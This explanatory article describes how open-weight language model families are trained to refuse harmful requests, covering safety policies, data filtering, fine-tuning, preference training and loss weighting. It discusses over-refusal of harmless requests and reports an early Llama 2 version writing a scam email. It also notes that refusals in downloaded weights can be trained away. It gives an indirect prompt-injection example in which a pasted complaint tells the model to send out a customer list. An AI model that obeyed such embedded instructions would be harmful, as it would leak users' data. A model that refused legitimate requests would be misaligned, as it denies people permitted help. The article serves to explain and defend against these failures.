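# How Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Nemotron models are trained for safety

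## Open-weight models and what safety training means

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to compute an answer from a prompt. Current releases consist of about two billion to more than a trillion weights, plus some code for running the model. Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and NVIDIA all release such models for free, after training them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or for sexual material about children.

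Safety training uses the same algorithms that teach a model to write code or keep to a format, but with different examples and scores. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. The weights don't come with a separate list of forbidden topics for the software to check before it answers.

### What a base model does with a harmful request

All of these models start as base models. During pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next a little more probable. NVIDIA (2026), on its page for the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, gives about 20 trillion tokens for this stage, a mix of crawled and synthetic code, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The resulting model is very good at continuing text and can produce facts,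 foreign languages and working programs, but nothing in pre-training marks its input as a question from someone who wants an answer. When given a question, it may answer, but it may also continue with four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions, or write a forum reply with a signature.

Now suppose the prompt asks for an email that poses as a bank to collect the reader's password. On the web, the text after such a request might be an example from a staff training article, a reply that supplies the email, an objection, or an unrelated post. The base model's output roughly reflects how often each of these occurs, and most of them are not refusals. Because nobody has trained the model to prefer objecting, it will usually write the email or something like it, for the same reason it would finish a recipe.

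Base models are no longer completely raw. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes filtering the pre-training data partly to reduce the risk of unsafe output. Filtering can leave a base model ignorant of some things, but it does not teach the model to decline requests. A base model will sometimes refuse anyway, because the web now contains many chatbot refusals for it to imitate. Developers have also started to introduce assistant-like material before post-training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2026) describes two "mid-training" phases between pre-training and post-training, the first with synthetic reasoning traces and the second with demonstrations of tool use. A model trained this way is already partway to being an assistant when post-training begins.

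Post-training first adds the format of a conversation, with a user's turn and a model's turn. A base model has had no particular reason to produce turns. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, pre-trained Gemma models end their output with an end-of-text marker, while post-trained ones use an end-of-turn marker. Once there are turns, there can be a policy about what belongs in the model's turn, including when the model should refuse.

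### How post-training changes the answer

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** comes first at Meta and NVIDIA, as it does nearly everywhere. The developer collects example conversations and trains the model to imitate the assistant's side of them, using the same learning rule as in pre-training. For safety, some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, or a sensitive question with a careful answer. After SFT the model will probably decline to write the fake bank email, because it has seen refusals after similar requests. It may also decline to explain how to recognise a fake bank email because the wording is similar, a mistake called over-refusal. It may still write the email if the request takes a form the examples did not cover.

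In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is a second model that the developer has trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices capture distinctions that imitation handles poorly. For the bank request, people can rank the email itself last, a stiff lecture above it, and a short refusal with an offer to help spot fraud above both.

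**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains the model directly on the same sort of pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For the bank request, the better answer is the refusal and the worse one is the email. In a second pair, for the harmless question about recognising fraud, the helpful answer is better than the refusal. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. In its basic form, it learns only from pairs prepared in advance, not from new answers the model writes during training.

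**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from this method. It is poorly suited to safety because no simple test can determine whether a paragraph about bank fraud educates readers or helps someone commit it. Developers who want to use reinforcement learning for safety therefore need another model, or a set of written criteria, to supply the score. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer, lists "safety RL" with reward signals that penalise policy violations and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. Without the reward for helpful answers, a model could get the highest score by refusing every request.

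**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a good small model from a large one, but the student also picks up the teacher's behavior, including its refusals if the teacher already had them when the developer recorded its output. Meta trained Muse Glimmer's base model on probabilities logged from the larger Muse Spark during Muse Spark's own pre-training. Muse Spark was still a base model then, so Glimmer did not learn a finished assistant's refusals at that stage. Meta distilled again during post-training, when Glimmer wrote the answers and Muse Spark supplied a target for every token. At that stage a student can learn to decline the bank request simply because its teacher would have.

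Developers do not agree on the order of these steps. Meta went from SFT to distillation and then to reinforcement learning, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that this consistently beat going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. NVIDIA put distillation last for Nemotron 3 Ultra, after a long round of reinforcement learning in many environments and some RLHF, to recover accuracy and improve performance across many kinds of task. Neither choice has much to do with safety. NVIDIA's outline of its stages lists code, mathematics, science, tool calling, instruction following and structured output, but does not name safety as a domain. This is fairly typical. Developers include safety examples in a process they design mainly for capability, and only a small share of the data concerns refusals.

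After safety training, the model refuses a prompt that the base model would have continued. Training has made the opening words of a refusal far more likely to follow this kind of request than the opening words of the email. The model can still write a convincing letter from a bank, and it needs this ability because a real bank might ask for one.

### Hosted and downloaded models

Users can reach a hosted model only through a provider's servers, so refusals are one of several safeguards. The developer can check inputs and outputs with guard models (separate classifiers for unsafe text), keep logs, and close accounts that send hundreds of suspicious requests. If someone finds a phrasing that gets past the safety training, the developer can fix the model for every user the same day.

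None of that comes with a download. Muse Glimmer's selling point is that it runs on a consumer graphics card with no network connection. Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, counted 136,783 downloads in a month for the compressed version alone. Meta can see that number, but it cannot recall those copies or see the prompts typed into them. A weakness discovered in December stays in every copy from August until the owner replaces that copy.

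Anyone who downloads a model can also change it. Weight editing is any change to a released model's parameters, whether by further training or direct alteration. Most of it is harmless and encouraged by developers, such as when a hospital tunes a model on its own forms or a university improves a model's performance in a language with few speakers. Meta offers Glimmer's full-precision weights specifically for fine-tuning and research. But refusal behavior isn't stored in a protected part of the weights, so further training can weaken it as easily as earlier training created it, sometimes unintentionally.

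Muse Spark is a good comparison because Meta has released it both as a hosted model and with open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the hosted model on 8 April 2026. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities, before safeguards, likely reached the "high risk" category of its own framework. It added several layers of mitigation before deploying the model in its Meta AI assistant. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), with support for further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

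Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model received additional safety post-training because open weights carry considerations of their own. Meta reports strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured and says that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. More safety training is sensible if the weights are the only layer that will reach the user, but it puts the developer in the strange position of reinforcing the layer that the user can edit. Test results for the released weights are little evidence of how a retrained copy will behave, because that copy is for practical purposes a different model.

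In a middle case, companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and Groq run Muse Spark Open on their own servers and sell access to it. They can filter and log as well as Meta could, but each host decides whether to do so, and a customer who dislikes the filters can run the model elsewhere.

The distinction also affects how to read developers' safety claims. In its model card for Gemma 4, Google DeepMind states that it ran all its safety tests without filters and found minimal policy violations. This is the right test because strangers will run the model without filters, although "minimal" does not specify how many violations there were. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer with safeguards that filter prompts and answers, and it advises others to deploy the model with guardrails too. That advice is good, but nothing obliges people who download the model to add filters, and if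 they don't, Meta's results make the model look safer than it is.

### The five families

**Meta** released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it is still the last model to carry the Llama name. Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists no newer Llama model. Llama's successor, Muse Spark, was closed at first, which worried developers who had built their projects on Llama, as DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports. Meta has since released two open-weight models. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, came out on 10 August 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Large models are often "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights at each step. Muse Spark Open can still run at home on two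 top-end Mac Studios.

Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that permits modification and commercial use. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Muse Spark Open has a new Muse Model License with some commercial limits. Meta released base weights for Llama 4, but its list of Glimmer files contains only the finished model in several precisions, an image encoder and a small helper model that speeds it up. *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the order of the training stages and the kinds of data, but not the amounts. Meta's most detailed public account of how it trains refusals is probably still the one for Llama 3, from 2024.

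**Google** makes Gemma, the open relative of its hosted Gemini models. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026 and its technical report in July. The family has five sizes, from an effective 2.3 billion parameters, for phones, to 31 billion, all under the Apache 2.0 license. Google publishes each size as a base model, which it calls pre-trained, and an instruction-tuned version. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* covers post-training only briefly. It refers back to Gemma 3's approach, describes an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and mentions that the team removed unsafe or toxic outputs from the training examples. It does not give the size of the safety data or explain how the team put it together.

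Because Google releases Gemma's base weights, anyone who wants a Gemma without safety training can download one without having to edit any weights. The base model is a poor assistant until somebody trains it, so its release matters more to competent users than to casual ones. It also helps researchers, who can compare a model before and after post-training to see what changed, which they cannot do with Glimmer.

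**Alibaba** develops Qwen, which it releases faster and in more sizes than any of the others. The Qwen3.5 generation began in February 2026. Its largest open model has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It placed a little below Gemma 4 31B in a June 2026 ranking of chat models by human voters, reproduced in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Qwen3.6 followed, and Meta chose to compare Glimmer with its 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the open models are licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba publishes base weights for only some sizes. In the 2025 Qwen3 generation, it released them for the smaller models but not the largest. The Qwen3 report remains the main source on Qwen's post-training, and it covers reasoning in far more detail than safety.

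**Mistral**, a French company, released Ministral 3 in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It published the weights of a base model, an instruction-following model and a reasoning model at each size. A technical report from January 2026 describes how Mistral made the smaller models by cutting down and distilling a larger one, then trained them with SFT, a form of DPO that uses freshly written answers, and reinforcement learning. Mistral says the least about safety of the five developers.

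**NVIDIA** sells the chips that most of the others train on, so it benefits when people build models. It released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, followed by Super and then, on 4 June 2026, Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Ultra is released under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for models and their data. NVIDIA has published base weights in this family since Nano. It also publishes much that the others keep private: large parts of the pre-training and fine-tuning data, the environments and datasets for reinforcement learning, and the full training recipe. Outsiders can therefore often read the examples that taught Nemotron what to refuse, whereas with the other four they have to infer this from the policy and the model's behaviour.

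## Choosing the safety policy and filtering the training data

Before anyone writes a training example, the developer has to decide which requests count as harmful and how the model should respond to each kind. The safety policy records those decisions. Annotators use it to label examples, and testers later use it to count violations. For the fake bank email, the policy needs a category that covers fraud and a rule for the reply, such as refusing outright or refusing and offering to help spot fraud. Most of what the five developers publish about their policies concerns the categories. NVIDIA explains most clearly how it chooses a reply.

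### The lists of harms

Google's list for Gemma 4 is short. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* names five kinds of content that the company's policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups
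- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people

The list gives each category a single line, so "dangerous content" has to cover everything from nerve agents to picking locks. The technical report gives no rule for where help becomes harmful. The bank email presumably belongs in that category too, although the list does not mention fraud.

Meta's categories are more specific. Alongside the models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta released a guard model, Llama Guard 3. It sorts harmful text into fourteen hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. Thirteen of these come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.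 The list predates the Muse models.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives Alibaba's most detailed list of safety categories, which is also for a guard model. Eight categories apply to both prompts and answers: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personally identifiable information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violation. A ninth, jailbreak, covers attempts to override the model's instructions and applies only to prompts. The "unethical acts" category is very broad and includes insults, stereotypes, defamation and extremism.

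The "politically sensitive topics" category covers deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or cause social harm. This is narrower than the name suggests, and an accurate account of a banned protest would be allowed under this wording. Deciding what is demonstrably false is hard, and the definition doesn't specify who should do it. In practice, the Qwen Team left much of this to other Qwen models, having several of them vote on labels for unlabelled examples, with a small set of human labels as a reference. If those models are biased about a historical event, the guard model will probably learn that bias.

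Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits certain content on its hosted products, such as the chatbot Le Chat, but expressly excludes the open-source models that people download. It sets rules for users, who can lose their accounts for breaking them, and doesn't specify how a model should answer. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the open models but doesn't mention a safety policy. However, ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories*, a machine-generated analysis, quotes a short list of banned uses from the model card of Mistral Medium 3.5 and interprets it as applying to open-weight copies through the usage policy. The November 2025 usage policy rules out that interpretation, so unless Mistral has since changed the policy, the list has little force for a downloaded model.

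This position seems deliberate. The first principle in the usage policy is "Be neutral". Mistral AI argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), its announcement of an open guard model, that no single set of harm categories is correct, because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Whoever deploys Shieldstral writes the policy as a yes-or-no question in plain language.

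The lists differ most outside the obvious crimes:

| Subject | Google (Gemma 4) | Meta (Llama Guard 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) | Mistral (hosted products only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Own category | Own category | Not named separately | Own category |
| Adult sexual content | Explicit content | Own category | Own category | Intimate images made without consent |
| False information | Not listed | Elections, defamation | Politics, history, public figures | Own category |
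| Privacy | Not listed | Own category | Own category | Own category |
| Copyright | Not listed | Own category | Own category | Under illegal activities |
| Legal, medical or financial advice | Not listed | Own category | Not listed | Banned without proper qualification |

A developer may still address a subject that is missing from its list of harmful content. Google, for example, leaves privacy off its list but filters personal data out of its training data.

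### The label "Controversial"

A list of categories does not specify how severe content must be to count as unsafe. Most guard models label content as either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "Controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or the application. A deployer can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

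Human annotators had produced few examples of this label, so the Qwen Team manufactured more. It had noticed that a classifier's tolerance depends on its training mix: doubling the share of safe examples made the classifier more permissive, and some borderline prompts moved from unsafe to safe. The team split its data into two halves. On the first half it trained a strict classifier and a loose one, by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and ran both on the second half. Where they disagreed, the label became "Controversial". Then it swapped the halves and repeated the process. (The technical report has the strict classifier learning from extra *safe* examples, which contradicts the team's own observation and is probably a slip.)

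"Controversial" means that an example lies between two thresholds, which the team set using results on a validation set. This makes the label easy to produce for more than a million examples, but it doesn't measure whether people disagree about them. A topic that bitterly divides the public can still be labeled "Safe" if both classifiers rate it safe.

The test results show how much other groups' safety policies vary. On ToxicChat, a public set of labelled prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed harm and false alarms. On another set, Aegis, the same model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Strict mode does better on Aegis because the people who labelled it applied a stricter policy than those who labelled ToxicChat.

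### How NVIDIA chooses a kind of answer

A prompt's category identifies its subject, which is often not enough to choose a reply. A request for a suicide method and a question about how to support a suicidal friend may both fall into the self-harm category. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an explicit response policy to deal with this, and calls it the main advance over the safety data for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano.

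NVIDIA starts from a library of prompts. It kept four existing collections of harmful requests and common jailbreaks, and added synthetic prompts that tempt a model into over-refusal, demographic bias or reproducing copyrighted text. It also added newer kinds of attack, including indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions sit inside a document the user asks the model to read. For each prompt, the policy takes three inputs:

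1. The prompt's metadata, meaning the information stored with it.
2. The safety category that annotators gave it.
3. The predictions of several small classifiers, which look for signs such as a risk of self-harm, the targeting of a demographic group, or embedded adversarial instructions.

Based on these, the policy assigns the prompt one of several response modes. NVIDIA names three: giving supportive resources such as a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, and answering the benign part of the request while ignoring the malicious part. NVIDIA then generates a training answer that fits the mode.

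Suppose a user writes that they can't see a reason to go on and asks whether anyone would notice. The prompt's category is self-harm, and the self-harm classifier gives it a high score. Refusing would be a bad way to reply to this person, so the policy selects supportive resources. The training answer responds to the distress and gives a helpline.

The request for a fake bank email falls in the fraud category, and none of the small classifiers flags anything. No part of the request is harmless enough to answer separately. The policy calls for a refusal, so the training answer declines in a sentence or two and explains that the email would help steal passwords.

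In a third case, a user pastes in a customer's complaint and asks for a summary, but one line of the complaint is an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The user's request is harmless, so a category based on it alone might well be "safe". The classifier for embedded instructions detects the line. The policy is to answer only the benign part, so the training answer summarises the complaint and does not act on the instruction.

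The last prompt asks how to recognise a fake bank email. Its wording resembles the fraud request's, so a careless annotator could put both in the same category. If its metadata marks it as a prompt written to expose over-refusal, that is a reason under the policy to answer it in full. NVIDIA doesn't name a mode for ordinary answers, though it must have some way of handling these prompts.

NVIDIA runs the whole procedure while preparing data. The released model was trained on answers that each fit a mode, but it does not contain the classifiers or look up a mode itself. NVIDIA's account also leaves out the full set of modes, the accuracy of the classifiers, and what happens when the inputs conflict, as when a message shows a real risk of self-harm and also contains a jailbreak.

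### Filtering the data

A policy can also decide what the model reads. Developers filter text before pre-training, and filter the example conversations again before post-training.

Meta described its filtering for Llama 3 fairly concretely. It removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, domains that ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and domains known for adult content. It counted "dirty words" to catch adult sites missing from its block lists, and applied similar filters to text in other languages. These methods take little enough compute to run on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, but they are imprecise. A block list misses a dangerous post on a respectable chemistry forum, and a word count can't reliably distinguish pornography from a page on sexual health. Meta does not list the safety standards or say how much text it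 removed.

Alibaba went further in labelling. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that annotated more than 30 trillion tokens, out of a corpus of 36 trillion, for educational value, field, domain and safety. After trying different mixes on small models, the team used the labels to choose the training mix document by document, whereas most earlier work had adjusted it only by source or domain. In its description of the data, the team does not say whether it deleted the text that scored badly on safety, used less of it, or kept it all.

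Google filters Gemma 4's pre-training data to reduce unsafe output, word-for-word recitation of training text, and the exposure of certain personal information and other sensitive data. Before post-training, Google removes more personal information, duplicates, and examples of "mistaken self-identification", such as an assistant claiming to be another company's model. To reduce made-up answers, Google also adds examples of hedging and of refusing because the model doesn't know the answer, rather than because the request is harmful. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* credits these examples with improving factual accuracy without making the model worse in other ways.

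The technical report does not define "unsafe" for the pre-training filter or give the share of text the filter removed. This is a serious omission because the filter's effect depends on what it removed. Removing slurs and pornography mostly changes the language a model uses, while removing laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens changes the information it learns. The second kind of filter might still matter after someone has trained away the model's refusals.

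Mistral would probably have published nothing about how it filters training data if the law had not required it. Its help pages tell customers that it does not disclose its training datasets or training logic. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a university index of AI companies' openness, gave it zero for disclosing how it processes data for Mistral Medium 3, which later served as a teacher for Ministral 3. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 mentions blacklists, proprietary filters and safety classifiers, but gives no amounts. The filtering it describes mainly targets illegal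 content, which is a narrower category than harmful content because much dangerous information is legal to publish.

These summaries are generally thin. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades those for Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and NVIDIA's older Nemotron Nano 12B v2 in the C range. The grades reflect the quality of the summaries, not of the data.

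No developer expects filtering alone to make a model safe. The Qwen Team needed unsafe answers to train Qwen3Guard and generated them with base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, because safety-trained models rarely produce any. That base model could still write harmful text on request, whatever filtering its training data had gone through.

### Strict or permissive

A stricter safety policy makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The increase in harmless requests refused is easy to underestimate because harmless requests are so much more common. As a hypothetical but not extreme example, suppose that 50 of every 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a stricter policy raises the refusal rate from 85% to 95% for harmful prompts and from 1% to 4% for harmless ones. For every 10,000 prompts, the model would then refuse five more harmful ones and about 300 more harmless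 ones.

That trade is worth irritating 300 users if one of the five requests is a serious attempt to make a nerve agent, but not if all five are for insulting poems. This is a good reason to set strictness separately for each category, and to avoid putting very different dangers in the same one. Google reports that Gemma 4 improved on safety over Gemma 3 while keeping unjustified refusals low, which would mean it avoided some of the trade-off, but it gives no figures for either.

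Open weights strengthen the case for a permissive policy. Since a determined attacker can edit the refusals away, a strict policy mainly burdens people who use the model as released. Deployers can add caution with a guard model or instructions, but they may have to retrain the model if over-refusal harms their medical or security product. Google partly shares this view and encourages developers to configure safeguards to suit their own product policies.

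The argument works only if deployers do so. A company with a legal department will probably write a policy and install something like Shieldstral to enforce it. Someone who runs Ministral on a laptop probably won't, and Mistral's usage policy does not cover them either. A refusal built into the model will stop many people who would misuse it, because most of them are not determined attackers. The developer should therefore train the model to refuse requests in the few categories that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as mass-casualty weapons and the sexual abuse of children, and accept some over-refusal. A permissive default makes more sense for insults, adult fiction and most medical questions, because the deployer usually knows more about the audience than the developer does.

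## Writing the supervised examples

A supervised example consists of a prompt and one answer for the model to imitate. The developer first decides what kind of answer each prompt should get. In 2023, paid annotators usually then wrote the answers. Now the answers more often come from another language model that follows written instructions, with a filter to catch its mistakes.

### What imitating a refusal teaches

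SFT applies the learning rule of pre-training to a narrower set of tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a training answer $y$, the loss at each token of the answer is

$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct token $y_t$, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

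Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. Otherwise, training would also teach the model to write requests for fake bank emails. Meta set the loss on prompt tokens to zero for Llama 2, and NVIDIA sums the loss only over output tokens for Nemotron 3 Super.

Suppose the training answer to that request is a refusal of 20 tokens, and the base model gives the first token a probability of 2%. The loss on that token is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. The later tokens are much easier to predict, because a sentence that opens as a refusal nearly always continues as one. If each of the other 19 has a probability of 90%, together they add about 2.0. The first token then accounts for about two-thirds of the loss, so the model mostly learns from this example to start refusing after this kind of prompt.

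The formula has no term for the answer the developer doesn't want. The fake email becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to 100% and the refusal now takes more of the total. The example also doesn't include the reason for refusing. The model has to learn from many such pairs which feature of the prompt matters, whether it is the fraud, the word "bank" or the request for an email. If every training prompt that mentions banks and passwords is paired with a refusal, a model that refuses all such prompts can still get a low loss. To prevent this, the developer has to include similar prompts with helpful answers.

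For models that reason before they answer, the training output begins with a reasoning trace. The model learns to imitate a passage that identifies the fraud, followed by a refusal based on that reasoning. By the time the model begins its answer, the trace has usually made a refusal likely.

### How NVIDIA generates its examples

NVIDIA reused four existing prompt collections for Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron Content Safety v2 and Gretel Safety Alignment v1 supply harmful requests, and Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K supply common jailbreaks. NVIDIA added its synthetic prompts to these and used a response policy to choose a kind of answer for each prompt.

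NVIDIA then generates the output in two passes, an approach it takes from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for training models to reason about safety rules before answering. The first pass produces a short reasoning trace. For the bank email, the reasoning would be that the message impersonates a bank to collect passwords, which is fraud, so the reply should briefly decline. The second pass produces the answer from the trace. NVIDIA wants this answer to follow the policy while mentioning it as little as possible, so the user should get a plain refusal.

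Finally, NVIDIA runs a content-moderation classifier on the answers and discards any that it flags as unsafe. If the generating model refuses to explain how to recognise a fake bank email, the refusal is a bad training example, but it contains nothing unsafe for the classifier to flag. Protection against over-refusal therefore has to come from the earlier steps.

Nemotron 3 Super can also answer without reasoning. To teach this mode, NVIDIA removed the reasoning traces from a random 3% of its SFT samples. If the same percentage applies to the roughly 45,000 safety examples, about 1,350 of them show a refusal without reasoning. That isn't many, although the model can presumably apply much of what it learned from the safety examples with reasoning.

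NVIDIA names the models that wrote many of its other examples, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, but not the one that wrote the safety answers. This omission matters because the student model imitates whatever the author model wrote, including opinions the prompt didn't ask for. While preparing data for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed these examples by searching for phrases such as "our values" and "our nation". A keyword search will miss answers that express the same views in neutral language.

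### From English to seven languages

The safety set for Super had about 45,000 examples in English. NVIDIA kept these examples for the larger Ultra model and translated them sentence by sentence into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

To find bad translations, NVIDIA translated each one back into English and measured how closely the result matched the meaning of the original prompt and answer. It dropped every example with a similarity below 0.8, which removed 10–15% of the examples in each language. Staff then read the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the filter was removing real failures.

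That should have left 38,000 to 40,000 examples in each language. NVIDIA sampled about 15,000 from each to keep the languages balanced. The final set has about 135,000 examples, with 45,000 in English and 90,000 across the other six languages, so English still has about three times as many as any other language.

With Llama 3, Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, though some languages benefited more than others from such transfer. It concluded that each language needed its own high-quality safety data.

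Translation provides only part of that. Back-translation can detect lost meaning, but not an accurately translated answer that is useless to the local user. If an English example refers a suicidal user to an American helpline, a faithful Japanese translation gives the same American number and still scores well. A translated set also lacks local slang, laws and scams unless somebody adds them.

### How much weight a short refusal gets

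By count, safety is a very small part of SFT. Super's 45,000 safety examples are about 0.6% of a total that NVIDIA puts at over 7 million. (The true share may be higher if NVIDIA repeated the safety set during training, as it did with small datasets for Nano.)

Their influence also depends on how the developer averages the loss. NVIDIA uses two methods in turn. In the first stage of SFT, it adds up the loss on every output token in a batch and divides by the number of those tokens:

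$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t}\ell_{c,t}}{\sum_{c} n_c}$$

where $c$ is a conversation in the batch and $n_c$ is its number of output tokens. Every token counts equally, so long answers count for more than short ones. In the second stage, NVIDIA averages within each conversation first, and then across the $N$ conversations in the batch:

$$L_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\left(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t}\ell_{c,t}\right)$$

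Now every conversation counts equally, whatever its length.

In a batch with one refusal of 40 tokens and one mathematical solution of 20,000, averaging over tokens gives the refusal 0.2% of the weight. Averaging over conversations gives it half, so each of its tokens counts 500 times as much as a token of the solution.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole dataset. Super's SFT covered about 80 billion tokens, or roughly 11,000 per sample. NVIDIA doesn't give the length of the safety examples, but if they average 500 tokens, including the reasoning trace, they would make up about 0.03% of the tokens. Switching to the second method would then raise their weight about twentyfold, to roughly their share of the samples.

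NVIDIA made the switch to restore a lost ability, not to improve safety. With a single stage of SFT, Super had become markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, such as finding one fact in a large document. NVIDIA reports that the second stage restored this ability while keeping the reasoning learned in the first. Judging from the formula, refusals probably benefit too, because they are also short outputs, but NVIDIA doesn't report measuring this.

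Ultra follows the same two-stage plan. The second stage covers about a sixth as many tokens as the first, judging by the number of packed sequences and the maximum sequence lengths that NVIDIA reports. Most of the training is therefore still in the stage that favours long answers.

When the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, developed Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe published in 2024, it found that weighting all tokens equally generally gave better results than the conversation average. It came across the question by accident, when its models performed differently from models it had trained with other software. This was largely because a popular library averaged the loss within each small batch before combining the batches. Depending on how a developer split up the work, this moved the training from equal token weighting towards the conversation average. The Tülu examples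 had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so even the longest could outweigh a 40-token refusal only about a hundredfold. There is more to gain from the conversation average when reasoning traces run to tens of thousands of tokens.

About 111,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 SFT prompts, or 12%, concerned safety or other requests that a model should not simply carry out. That is nearly twenty times Super's share, but only about two and a half times as many examples. NVIDIA's percentage is low mainly because the rest of its dataset, such as code, mathematics and tool use, has grown so large.

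### Meta's older methods

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, people still wrote most supervised examples. Meta had millions of examples from other sources but found many of them too similar or poor in quality, and it got better results from a smaller set that it commissioned. It stopped at 27,540 annotations for helpfulness and safety combined.

For safety, annotators first tried to write a prompt that would make the model misbehave, then wrote the answer it should have given. Meta told them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and add further information if possible. Meta collected only a few thousand of these examples. By then, the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so there was little reason to pay for more.

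However, those answers were not reliable. When Meta asked an early supervised version of Llama 2-Chat for a scam email requesting $10,000, the model wrote a competent one about a robbery abroad. A later version, trained after Meta added RLHF, refused.

Meta also used **context distillation**, which lets a model write better examples for itself. The method has three steps:

1. Put a safety instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", in front of a harmful prompt.
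2. Let the model answer. With the instruction in view, its answer is usually safer.
3. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model to give that answer to the prompt alone.

The model learns to behave as if the instruction were always present. Meta generated many versions of the instruction from templates by varying adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". Answers were even safer when Meta also named the prompt's risk category and supplied an outline for the reply. For misinformation, the outline had the model refute the claim, give evidence, and suggest further reading.

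The method led to more false refusals on harmless prompts, and even on harmful ones it could turn a good answer into a vague one full of generic concerns. Meta therefore used it only on harmful prompts, and kept the new answer only if a safety reward model scored it above the original.

Distillation also had a weaker effect than the instruction itself. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta still used a safety prompt in all the evaluations in its Llama 2 report to improve the results further, and later made that prompt the default in its official code. Meta's published scores therefore reflect both the weights and the prompt, but users could remove the prompt.

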